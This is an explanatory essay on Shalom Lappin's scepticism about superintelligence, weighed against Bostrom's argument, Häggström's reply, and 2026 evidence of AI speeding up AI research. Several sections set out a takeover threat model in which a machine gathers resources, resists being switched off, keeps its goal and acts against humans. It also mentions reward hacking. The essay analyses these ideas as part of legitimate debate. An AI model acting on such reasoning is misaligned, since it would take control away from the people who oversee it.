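# Shalom Lappin's scepticism about superintelligence, 2016 to 2026

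## Who Shalom Lappin is and which arguments he rejects

Shalom Lappin is a computational linguist, a researcher who uses computer models to study language. He criticises the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. That idea usually involves superintelligence, an artificial system that far surpasses humans at virtually every kind of thinking. People who take the idea seriously speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Lappin thinks they are worried about the wrong thing. The summary of his 2025 book in Queen Mary University of London's *New Book* (2025) separates "imagined dangers" from the problems that AI is already creating, and lists tech monopolies, disinformation, bias and inequality among the book's topics.

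Lappin's staff profile, King's College London's *Professor Shalom Lappin*, records a doctorate in philosophy from Brandeis University in 1976, posts in philosophy and then linguistics in Israel and Canada, and four years from 1989 in the natural language group at IBM's Watson research centre. He moved to London in 1993, first to SOAS and then to King's, where he has worked in both the philosophy and the computer science departments. The British Academy elected him a fellow in 2010. From 2015 to January 2023 he directed a centre for linguistic theory and probability at the University of Gothenburg, and he now holds a part-time chair in natural language processing (the engineering of systems that translate, summarise or answer questions) at Queen Mary University of London. According to a November 2026 item on the university's *Prof Shalom Lappin* page, he has long asked whether an AI model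 that matches people at a cognitive task does the task in the same way they do.

### A critic who tests the systems

Much of his research concerns sentence acceptability, which is how natural a sentence sounds to a native speaker. Theoretical linguists often sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, but Lappin and his colleagues treat acceptability as a matter of degree. They ask whether a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights) can predict these degrees after training only on ordinary text, without labels showing which sentences are acceptable.

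Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, with Lappin among the co-authors, took 50 sentences from English Wikipedia and ran each through machine translation into four languages and back. This gave them 250 sentences, originals included, with all sorts of damage. Volunteers paid through a crowdsourcing site rated them on a four-point scale. The researchers then looked at the probability that various language models assigned to each sentence. Raw probability is a poor guide here, because a long sentence or one with rare words comes out as improbable however well formed it is. One correction that Lappin's group had used in earlier work is a score called SLOR:

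SLOR(S) = (log P(S) − log U(S)) / length(S)

P(S) is the probability that the model gives the sentence S, and U(S) is the probability S would have based only on how frequent its individual words are. Subtracting U removes the effect of rare words, and dividing removes the effect of length. The result is roughly how much the arrangement of the words contributes.

The predictions were decent and later improved. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that the best network in a 2017 study had a correlation of 0.53 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best models of 2020 had correlations between 0.70 and 0.74, using a different correction that adjusts only for length. The two studies used different sentences, so the comparison is loose. The 2020 models were early transformers, the design behind today's large language models (LLMs). LLMs are networks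 that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next or a missing word, and they often get further training to follow instructions.

Lappin has also tested whether networks learn grammatical structure. In "The letters from the lawyer in the capital were late", the verb agrees with "letters", although two other nouns are closer to it. He and Jean-Philippe Bernardy tested several kinds of network on such sentences in 2017. The networks did reasonably well, but they did worse as the number of intervening nouns increased, as people do.

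Results like these have put Lappin in dispute with other linguists. In *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, he and Lau defended their probabilistic account of acceptability against one group of linguists. In *Assessing the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models* (2023), Lappin attributes to Noam Chomsky and others the view that LLMs do little more than recombine their training data, and he calls it false.

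Scepticism about superintelligence is fairly common among people who build AI. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared the fear to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives must be close. Lappin is more unusual because he thinks better of LLMs than many of their critics do and still finds superintelligence far-fetched, so nobody can attribute his doubts to ignorance or dislike of the technology. But his expertise is in what networks learn from data. The argument he rejects depends just as much on what a very capable machine would try to do, and acceptability ratings provide no evidence about that.

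### Good's explosion and Kurzweil's curve

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom (2014) quotes the passage in *Superintelligence*, including Good's claim that this machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

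Good was hopeful about this. The extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* include his opinion that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and his forecast that one would more likely than not exist before 2000. The forecast was wrong, which counts against his sense of timing but not obviously against his reasoning.

Good's definition does not establish that a machine able to design a better machine would start an intelligence explosion, because that depends on the size of each improvement. If every generation adds half as much ability as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain, and progress levels off. If every generation adds at least as much as the last, and does it in less time, ability grows faster and faster.

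Ray Kurzweil, an American futurist, reached a similar conclusion from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. *AI Dangers* (2017), by Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes his case as an argument by analogy: the power of hardware has grown exponentially, the power of AI will grow along with it, and superintelligent machines must therefore come. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of work on AI and human extinction, Kurzweil expects the "singularity", his name for the explosion, in 2045, and 20,000 years' worth of technological progress within this century. He also expects humans to stay in control. The astronomer Martin Rees, who takes threats to civilisation very seriously, placed Kurzweil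 at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it.

### Bostrom's argument in five steps

The version that made existential risk from AI a respectable topic is the work of Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford. It takes the explosion from Good and adds an account of what the machine would want. Reduced to its skeleton, it runs like this:

1. Machines can reach human-level general ability.
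2. They can then improve themselves quickly.
3. High ability does not bring benign goals.
4. Most goals give a reason to gain resources and resist being stopped.
5. So humans could lose control for good.

Steps 1 and 2 come from Good, except that Bostrom requires less of the first machine. Good's machine is already better than everyone at everything when the explosion starts. In a passage quoted in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar 2016), Bostrom allows that the first system might be "sub-human in most respects" so long as it has a talent for coding and AI research. A machine's failure at many things people find easy is therefore weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks.

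Steps 3 and 4 are easiest to follow with Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible.

Step 3 is a reply to the objection that nothing so clever would care about something so stupid. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Because that kind of skill can serve any end, he argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. Bostrom adds that a simple goal like making paper clips would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

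The thesis shows only that a brilliant machine with an awful goal is possible, so intelligence alone can't be relied on to make a machine kind. It gives no probability that engineers will build such a machine.

Step 4 concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. The paper clip machine would make more paper clips if it had more steel, had more factories or were smarter. It would make no more if someone switched it off, and fewer if someone gave it a new goal. It therefore has reason to gather resources, improve itself, stay switched on and keep its goal as it is, even though it has no interest in power itself. It would have the same reasons if its goal were to calculate digits of pi. It would also have reason to act against humans without hating them, because they might interfere and their bodies are made of usable matter.

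A more modest goal does not obviously help. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paper clips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, then to check the check, and so on for as long as each check slightly raised its confidence and did not interfere with its goal.

Bostrom attaches conditions to step 4 that popular retellings tend to omit. The reasons to expand without limit are strongest for a machine that has no serious rivals and can get more resources with very little effort. He concedes that the calculation may come out differently among competitors of similar strength, and that this case is not well understood. Burden et al. question the more basic assumption that a superintelligence would maximise one quantity. People are the most generally intelligent creatures known, and they do not obviously maximise anything. Burden et al. think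 it is an open question whether advanced AI would. If it would not, the paper clip machine is a poor model of it and step 4 is much weaker.

Step 5 combines the earlier steps. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips may behave well as long as that produces the most paper clips. Bostrom argues that it will stop behaving well once it is powerful enough to make more without people. If it is far more capable than its makers by then, they will not get a second chance.

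### "Will" and "if"

Kurzweil and Bostrom make quite different claims, though people often conflate them because both talk about machines that outgrow their makers. Kurzweil holds that steps 1 and 2 will happen on a schedule, and he is cheerful about the consequences. Bostrom argues only that if steps 1 and 2 happen before anyone has worked out how to control the result, steps 3 and 4 make catastrophe a serious prospect. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, which Undark quotes, he writes that "it is no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is near, or that anyone can predict the date with precision. In the first chapter, he writes that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises", and he gives up the word "singularity" as more trouble than it is worth. He also makes fun of the forecasters, whose expected date for human-level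 AI has slipped by about a year every year since the 1940s.

So an objection to extrapolating Moore's law can refute Kurzweil's argument without affecting Bostrom's. The same is true of the observation that the AI of a given year is nowhere near human level, because it counts against a timetable and Bostrom does not offer one.

Bostrom is still open to criticism. An "if" gives people a reason to act only when the condition has a real chance of coming true, and Bostrom plainly believes that it has. He writes that an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost attention even if its probability were known to be only moderately small, which is still much more than a bare possibility. He also calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of such an explosion. Agar, a philosopher who rejects the alarm, thinks Bostrom conflates the claim that a superintelligence bent on human extinction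 would be very hard to stop with the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce one. Agar accepts that the thought experiments support the first claim but denies that they support the second. That seems right about the paper clip machine taken alone, which was never evidence about what engineers are likely to build. To defeat Bostrom, and not only Kurzweil, a critic therefore has to show either that steps 1 and 2 are too improbable to plan for or that something is wrong with steps 3 and 4.

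Lappin sets out his own views in the 2017 article with Dubhashi, the 2023 paper on the strengths and weaknesses of LLMs, a set of lectures in 2024, the 2025 book based on them, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, and the June 2026 paper comparing LLMs with people.

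## The 2017 article against superintelligence and Häggström's reply

In May 2016 Lappin and Dubhashi gave a joint seminar in Gothenburg titled "AI Dangers: Imagined and Real". Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers, had recently published *Here Be Dragons*, a book on the hazards of new technology that takes superintelligence seriously. To his surprise, the speakers spent much of the seminar attacking that book and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In February 2017 Lappin and Dubhashi published an article with the same title as the seminar in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals.

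Dubhashi and Lappin start their three-page article with an open letter of January 2015, in which well-known technologists and AI researchers called for research on AI's effects on society, and complain that the press turned it into a prophecy of doom. They then challenge the idea of an intelligence explosion and three people who believe in it or worry about it: Kurzweil, a "philosopher" and a "mathematician". The philosopher is Bostrom. The mathematician must be Häggström, whom they name later, although the reference number beside the word leads to John Markoff's book about people and machines working together, which is listed one line below Häggström's.

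### Chips, labels and narrow tasks

Against Kurzweil, they argue that Moore's law describes the speed of hardware, that physics will eventually halt it, and that it implies nothing about the pace of AI. That is enough to refute the claim that superintelligence must come. But they also write that faster processors and larger datasets were "the driving force" behind the recent successes of neural networks. If so, better hardware helped cause better AI, and Kurzweil's argument rested on more than an analogy. AI companies have since invested heavily in the expectation that more hardware will improve AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

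The next objection concerns how the networks of 2016 learned. Nearly all the big advances had come from supervised learning, in which people label each training example with the right answer, such as "cat" or "bus" for a photograph. Most of the world's data has no labels, so Dubhashi and Lappin called learning without labels a major open challenge.

That challenge was soon met. LLMs get most of their knowledge from plain text by learning to predict the next word, so nobody has to label the text. Lappin was in a good position to foresee this, since his own experiments on sentence acceptability used networks trained on unlabelled text.

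They also objected that the advances were all in narrow tasks such as recognising images, and that general learning would need complex reasoning. How well LLMs reason is still in dispute, and Lappin's later papers take it up. Narrowness is no longer a serious objection. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. To find out whether AI could replace them, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from the group's own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The answer was "not yet", but nobody would have run such a test in 2016, because image classifiers can't draft articles.

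### Machines that help to build machines

Dubhashi and Lappin pointed out that no learning algorithm of the time worked in the self-improvement loop that Good had imagined. A network that sorted photographs, for example, played no part in designing its successor. Dubhashi wrote more harshly on Facebook that talk of AI systems rewriting themselves betrayed "a total lack of understanding of where AI currently is". Häggström answered that the argument had always been about what might happen after a breakthrough, possibly a distant one, and not about current systems.

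AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. The News International reports that it writes over 75% of production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. How much this speeds up the work overall is less clear. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development while humans remained involved, with no significant end-to-end acceleration. But on November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

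The two statements may both be true. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) says Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next model. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own. AI could greatly speed up each of those jobs but shorten the whole process only a little if most of the time goes on something else, such as training a large model. Google also had some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report, while its lab's chief had some reason to play it up in a newspaper interview.

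Evidence of a larger effect comes from Anthropic. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff working inside the company for eleven weeks before it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise it. On METR's main public measure, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

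A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it would take an enormous increase in researchers' productivity. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.) Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

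rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling this rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas running out and arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

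A great deal depends on that "if", and a year of faster progress doesn't settle whether the gains will keep growing or level off. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for an explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. METR looked for obstacles and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The 2017 objection no longer describes AI accurately, because AI now helps to improve AI, although people still steer most of the work. A sceptic now has to argue about rates of return, as Thorstad does.

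### Spurts, a worm and a game of Go

Dubhashi and Lappin also denied that progress in AI had been exponential "in any meaningful sense". They wrote that it came in irregular and often unanticipated spurts. Researchers today do fit growth rates to benchmark scores, but the results are rough. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the analysis. The objection is strong against Kurzweil's smooth curve but weak against Bostrom, because if breakthroughs arrive without warning, the lack of one in 2016 is little reassurance about 2036. Bostrom had also disclaimed any timetable.

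Kurzweil had proposed building AI by sending tiny devices through the brain to map its wiring, then copying that wiring into a computer. Dubhashi and Lappin replied that a wiring diagram is not enough to reproduce thought. For example, researchers had essentially the full diagram for a nematode worm by 2006, but had learned little from it about how even that simple brain works. Dubhashi and Lappin added that many of Europe's leading neuroscientists had revolted against the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro research programme, because they doubted its basic assumptions.

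This is a good argument against one route to superintelligence. It doesn't rule out the others because, as the same article notes, engineers build jets rather than machines that fly like birds. Engineers likewise built LLMs without mapping a brain, and the models' improvement hasn't depended on what anyone understands about the nematode.

The article also says that Bostrom and Häggström showed "a striking lack of engagement" with the actual state of AI. To fill this gap, it asks which existing technique comes closest to Bostrom's paper clip machine. Its answer is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to get as much as possible of a numerical reward, which for Bostrom's machine would be the number of paper clips. DeepMind had used the technique to play Atari games and to beat the world champion at Go, but the article describes it as still "in a thoroughly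 primitive state" for more complex tasks.

Reinforcement learning has since become an ordinary part of building LLMs. Mowshowitz reports that the internal data Anthropic showed METR included measurements of its reinforcement learning. Dubhashi and Lappin picked this technique as the closest match to a paper clip machine, but thought it too primitive to worry about. It now helps to produce the most capable systems there are, though that doesn't make an LLM a paper clip machine. Closer engagement with the technology of 2014 would not obviously have made Bostrom's book better, since it might have become a book about image classifiers.

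### "Mere logical possibility"

Dubhashi and Lappin's main argument is that much, if not all, of the case for existential risk rests on "mere logical possibility". Superintelligent machines are logically possible, but so are countless other threats. They say that the response to a threat should depend on a good estimate of the risk and enough understanding of the underlying science or technology to do something about it. They think climate change and CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, meet both conditions, and that superintelligence meets neither.

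Biologists know how CRISPR cuts DNA, but the chance that it leads to a catastrophe also depends on who uses it and for what, which is much harder to estimate.

The larger difficulty is that the authors make two conflicting claims about superintelligence. They judge its probability to be "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and add, without citing a survey, that most leading AI researchers agree. In the next sentence they write that AI is far from the stage where credible risk assessment is possible. If nobody can assess the risk, the authors can say at most that it is unknown, not that it is exceedingly small.

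Much also depends on what "foreseeable" means. If it means ten years, they have almost been proved right, since no superintelligence exists in December 2026. If it means the rest of the century, facts about the image classifiers of 2016 are weak evidence for their claim.

Assessing the risk has become somewhat more practical since then. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. These judgements come from people with access to internal data and rest on much more than logical possibility, though they are far less firm than a climate forecast.

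Dubhashi and Lappin approved of one kind of safety research. They praised "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei (now the head of Anthropic) and colleagues, for basing its concerns on real machine learning and for starting a discussion of practical ways to make AI systems safe and reliable. One problem in the paper is how to stop a machine from finding unwanted ways to score well on a badly designed reward, which is similar to the worry about paper clips but on a scale that engineers can work with.

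### Häggström and the swans

Häggström replied on his blog the same month. His complaint was about the burden of proof, and he coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for it, after the philosopher of science Karl Popper. Popper is famous for pointing out that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. A vulgopopperian, in Häggström's sense, is so fond of this asymmetry that he sees it in every dispute. He puts the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis he dislikes, and takes the opposing hypothesis to be true until someone conclusively proves the one he dislikes.

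Häggström set out the dispute as a choice between two hypotheses:

- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not reach it by 2100 except by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and is within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

Nobody in Gothenburg disputed that superintelligence is possible in principle. Häggström's impression was that he, Lappin and Dubhashi all thought that intelligence comes from physical processes and that the human brain is not the best possible design. They disagreed about whether engineers could build a superintelligent machine this century. By his account, Lappin and Dubhashi held that H1 stands until somebody builds one, much as the claim that all swans are white stands until somebody finds a black one. He said they dismissed all the evidence for H2 as mere logical possibilities. He complained that they thought mentioning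 one potential complication was enough to dismiss Kurzweil's proposal to copy the brain.

Häggström then imagined a critic with the opposite prejudice, who argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a definite obstacle, perhaps a theorem that the only way to find a design is blind search through an astronomically large number of them. The critic concludes that until someone produces the theorem, H1 is a mere logical possibility and H2 should be preferred. Häggström thought this argument exactly as arbitrary as what he had heard at the seminar.

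An exchange on Facebook finally prompted Häggström to write the post. The remarks he objected to were Dubhashi's, not Lappin's. Someone asked whether H2 might be improbable and still deserve attention because so much was at stake. Dubhashi answered that he and Lappin had not considered the chance of a black hole at CERN destroying the world either. Häggström objected that physicists had published strong arguments for thinking a disaster at CERN's collider very unlikely, and that nobody had done the equivalent for AI. Dubhashi asked whether one really had to compute the probability of every scenario, "however crazy", before calling other things more pressing, and a few lines later asked Häggström for evidence.

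Häggström is right about the asymmetry, but he is a little hard on the article. Its points about labels, narrow tasks and the missing loop go beyond a demand for proof and give reasons to doubt H2. But these reasons are weak for a period of more than 80 years, and most of them stopped being true within ten. Treating two hypotheses evenly also doesn't make them equally probable, and Häggström gave no probability for H2. Unlike his opponents, he had no strong opinion about which hypothesis was true, as he said in the comments.

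### Eight million expected deaths

The question on Facebook deserved a better answer, and some arithmetic helps to show why. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that superintelligence kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 8,000,000 deaths.

A very unlikely disaster can therefore matter as much as a near-certain one that kills eight million people. The expected loss would fall below 1,000 deaths only if the probability were below 1 in 8 million.

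Dubhashi and Lappin would probably answer that the 1 in 1,000 is invented, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to work out a rate. Someone else could choose 1 in a billion, which gives eight deaths, with equal justification. And almost any made-up probability produces an alarming result when multiplied by the whole human population, whether the risk is AI or black holes at CERN.

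This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the eight million as a finding, but it doesn't save the article's argument, because "exceedingly small" is also an invented estimate. Ignoring the risk because it is small requires confidence that its probability is no more than a few in a million. Physics can justify that confidence about the collider, but observations of how neural networks learned in 2016 can't justify it for AI.

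The authors' other condition, that people must understand a threat well enough to respond to it, is a better answer. An expected loss is a reason to act only if some action reduces it. If safety research could cut the imagined 1 in 1,000 risk by a hundredth, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, but if it could achieve nothing, the expected loss of eight million lives would be no reason to fund it. It was reasonable in 2017 to doubt that much useful research could be done, but the authors had just praised a paper that proposed some. It's hard to see why research on badly designed rewards should be sensible for today's machines but pointless for much more capable ones.

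### The half of the argument they left alone

Dubhashi and Lappin aim nearly all of the article at steps 1 and 2 of Bostrom's argument, that machines can reach human-level ability and then improve themselves quickly. They also describe steps 3 and 4, retelling the paper clip story accurately and calling this argument "more subtle" than Kurzweil's, but they never say what is wrong with it. Their objection that a scenario is merely logically possible fits the paper clip machine rather well, but they use it against the arrival of superintelligence instead.

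Attacking steps 1 and 2 was reasonable in 2017, when they looked like the weak ones, but it left them with few other arguments if machines improved faster than they expected. Häggström's blog post also leaves out what a superintelligence would do, since H1 and H2 are both about whether it is attainable. He took up that question in June, at a conference in Gothenburg. In his talk, *Should Apocalyptic AI Scenarios Be Taken Seriously?* (2017), he asked whether people can assume they would stay in control after a breakthrough had produced machines more capable than themselves.

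## Lappin's 2023 and 2026 papers on what language models can do

By 2023, the complaint that AI was narrow and depended on labelled data no longer applied to LLMs. Lappin gave a talk about them at Queen Mary that June, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and published *Assessing the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models* online in November. In it, he sorts the criticisms of LLMs into four weak ones, which he answers, and six strong ones, which he accepts.

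### Four criticisms he rejects

Some of Lappin's evidence that LLMs do more than return their training data comes from outside language. Transformers can predict the properties of proteins and help to read medical scans. In one experiment in a simulated world, agents built with LLMs carried out complex commands that were absent from their training data.

Another criticism is that LLMs lack grounding, because a system that has only seen text can't know what words refer to. Lappin replies that the way words occur together reveals a good deal of their meaning. In any case, newer models also learn from images, and GPT-4 could explain what was funny about a photograph.

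Chomsky and the psychologist Gary Marcus object that LLMs have no symbols, meaning explicit rules such as those of a grammar. Lappin thinks this objection assumes what it should prove, because people may not store their language as rules either. Researchers have tried building sentence structure into neural networks, usually with little benefit. In a 2019 experiment that Lappin worked on, doing so made the network worse.

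Marcus and Chomsky also say that people don't learn language the way networks do. Lappin considers this an open question, but he doesn't think the answer matters for engineering. Networks are devices for doing tasks, and he writes that criticising them for not working like humans is like objecting to aircraft because they don't fly like birds.

### Six criticisms he accepts

Two of the strong criticisms are about whether LLMs help explain human language. First, LLMs need vastly more words than any child hears, so their success doesn't show that children learn in the same way. Second, human languages tend to balance brevity against content, but in one experiment, older networks that had to communicate with each other gave their most frequent messages the longest codes. Lappin argues that if LLMs share this tendency, they can't tell a plausible human language from an implausible one.

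The fragility of LLMs' inference bears more directly on what they can do. In a standard test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Some men are playing a sport" follows from a description of men playing soccer. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, did well on such tests but poorly on new sets of examples, and swapping a few words could bring a transformer's accuracy close to chance. BERT also kept scoring well after researchers trained it on nonsense sentences, so it was probably picking up surface patterns and not meaning. People make mistakes in inference too, but their performance declines more gradually.

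To illustrate that language models invent facts, Lappin describes a lawyer who sued the airline Avianca and cited six precedents that the judge could not find. The lawyer had got them from ChatGPT and had asked it whether the cases were real. Lappin adds that training on images doesn't solve this problem, because a description of a picture of a unicorn can be accurate without describing any real animal.

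Lappin objects to corporate control of language model research. Only large technology companies can afford to build models the size of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), or GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Most other researchers end up as clients who adapt the companies' products, while questions of less commercial interest, such as how to learn from small amounts of data, get little attention.

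The last strong criticism is that LLMs are opaque, in that nobody can generally work backwards from a model's output to see how it got there. Lappin and Bernardy built a transparent network, in which every step is reversible. It was good at matching nested brackets in artificial languages but did badly on verb agreement in real ones.

The 2023 paper is evidence only about Lappin's view of LLMs' capabilities. It does not discuss extinction or loss of control over AI, and when Lappin writes about control, he means companies' control over research. He treats opacity as a problem of scientific explanation. It would also matter to Bostrom's argument, because people who can't see how a machine reaches its outputs will have trouble checking what it is pursuing.

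### Abstracts, stories and knapsacks

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, from June 2026, Lappin compares people with LLMs on newer tests, including a harder version of the inference task. In that version, Sadat and Caragea (2024) tested people and models on pairs of sentences from publications in five subfields of computer science. They scored the results by F1, which penalises both wrong labels and missed ones and has a maximum of 100. Experts scored 89.33 and non-experts 79.78. The best model, RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, scored 77.2 after training on the task. Llama-2, an LLM that Meta released in 2023, scored only 51.77, but it had seen just three examples.

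Lappin also co-authored a study of storytelling. People and five LLMs wrote stories for the same sequences of film images, and the researchers measured coherence in five ways, such as whether characters persist from one sentence to the next. With a short prompt, the human stories averaged 0.50 and the best models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, averaged 0.45. With a longer prompt that drew attention to every image, the gap narrowed, with people at 0.48 and GPT-4o at 0.46.

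The human stories were also less predictable, which Lappin thinks may support the intuition that people write more originally. But the researchers measured predictability with LLMs, which would be expected to predict other LLMs' prose more easily than people's. The coherence scores are better evidence, though a gap of 0.02 is too small to suggest much of a barrier.

On planning, Lappin relies on Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), who gave versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 three classic optimisation problems. The models had to colour a network with as few colours as possible so that no neighbours matched, find the shortest route through a set of places, and fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Duchnowski and colleagues used both the textbook wording and rewordings that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew. A crude method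 that always takes the best-looking next step did as well as or better than most of the LLMs.

Lappin treats the rewording as a kind of out-of-domain test (one on material unlike the training data) and concludes that LLMs have difficulty with general reasoning. The graph he reproduces doesn't support this very well, because it plots accuracy on the textbook wording. It shows that large problems are harder than small ones, as they are for everybody. A round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 possible routes, and one through 20 has about 61 million billion. Duchnowski and colleagues tested no people, as Lappin points out, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

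The scientific inference test also fits poorly with Lappin's argument. When Sadat and Caragea tested RoBERTa on a different subfield from the one it had trained on, its score fell by only about 2%. The steep declines that Lappin reports for inference come from the older work on BERT.

Overall, Lappin concludes that LLMs are "neither stochastic parrots nor agents of general intelligence". (A stochastic parrot strings likely words together without understanding them.) He finds that LLMs often match or beat people on linguistic tasks, but appear to rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition rather than deep reasoning that carries over between domains.

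### From old models to future ones

This was a fair description of many of the models in the experiments, but those models were not the best available in June 2026. BERT was eight years old, Llama-2 three and GPT-4o two. Some lag is unavoidable because experiments take time to run and publish, and the storytelling and medical studies did use newer models. Lappin makes no forecast in the paper, and he names better transfer between domains as a goal for future research. The results are an argument against superintelligence only if later models will share the same weaknesses.

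The paper describes a weakness in transformers that later disappeared. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested several transformers on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". The models were almost perfect without "near the cabinet", but fell below chance when those words were added, while people generally do better. Lampinen (2024) noticed that people in such experiments get instructions, while the models had got none. With two examples in the prompt, a fairly small LLM did at least as well as people, and a larger one beat them on almost every structure, so the apparent limit had come at least partly from the way researchers tested the models.

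### What AI proved in late 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of reasoning than any in Lappin's paper. A month before he finished the paper, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of dots can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the proof applied unexpected ideas from algebraic number theory to an elementary question in geometry. This looks a lot like transfer between domains. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had helped check the proof, called it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far.

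It soon had company. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports. Three weeks later came the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about how hard it is to solve logic puzzles of a kind called 3-SAT. Such a puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least

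2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than 0.

If c were 0.1, for instance, every ten extra variables would double the work, however large the puzzle already was. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on October 26 that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with a refutation of its own. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

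2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent now grows more slowly than n, so doubling the work takes more and more extra variables as the puzzle gets larger. This rules out every fixed c. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both companies' proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

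The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions amounts to trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Brunner and colleagues also show that many results that depended on the hypothesis still hold, with slightly weaker exponents, if one assumes an older hypothesis instead. But the proof is no less a feat of reasoning. Theorists had relied on the hypothesis since 1999.

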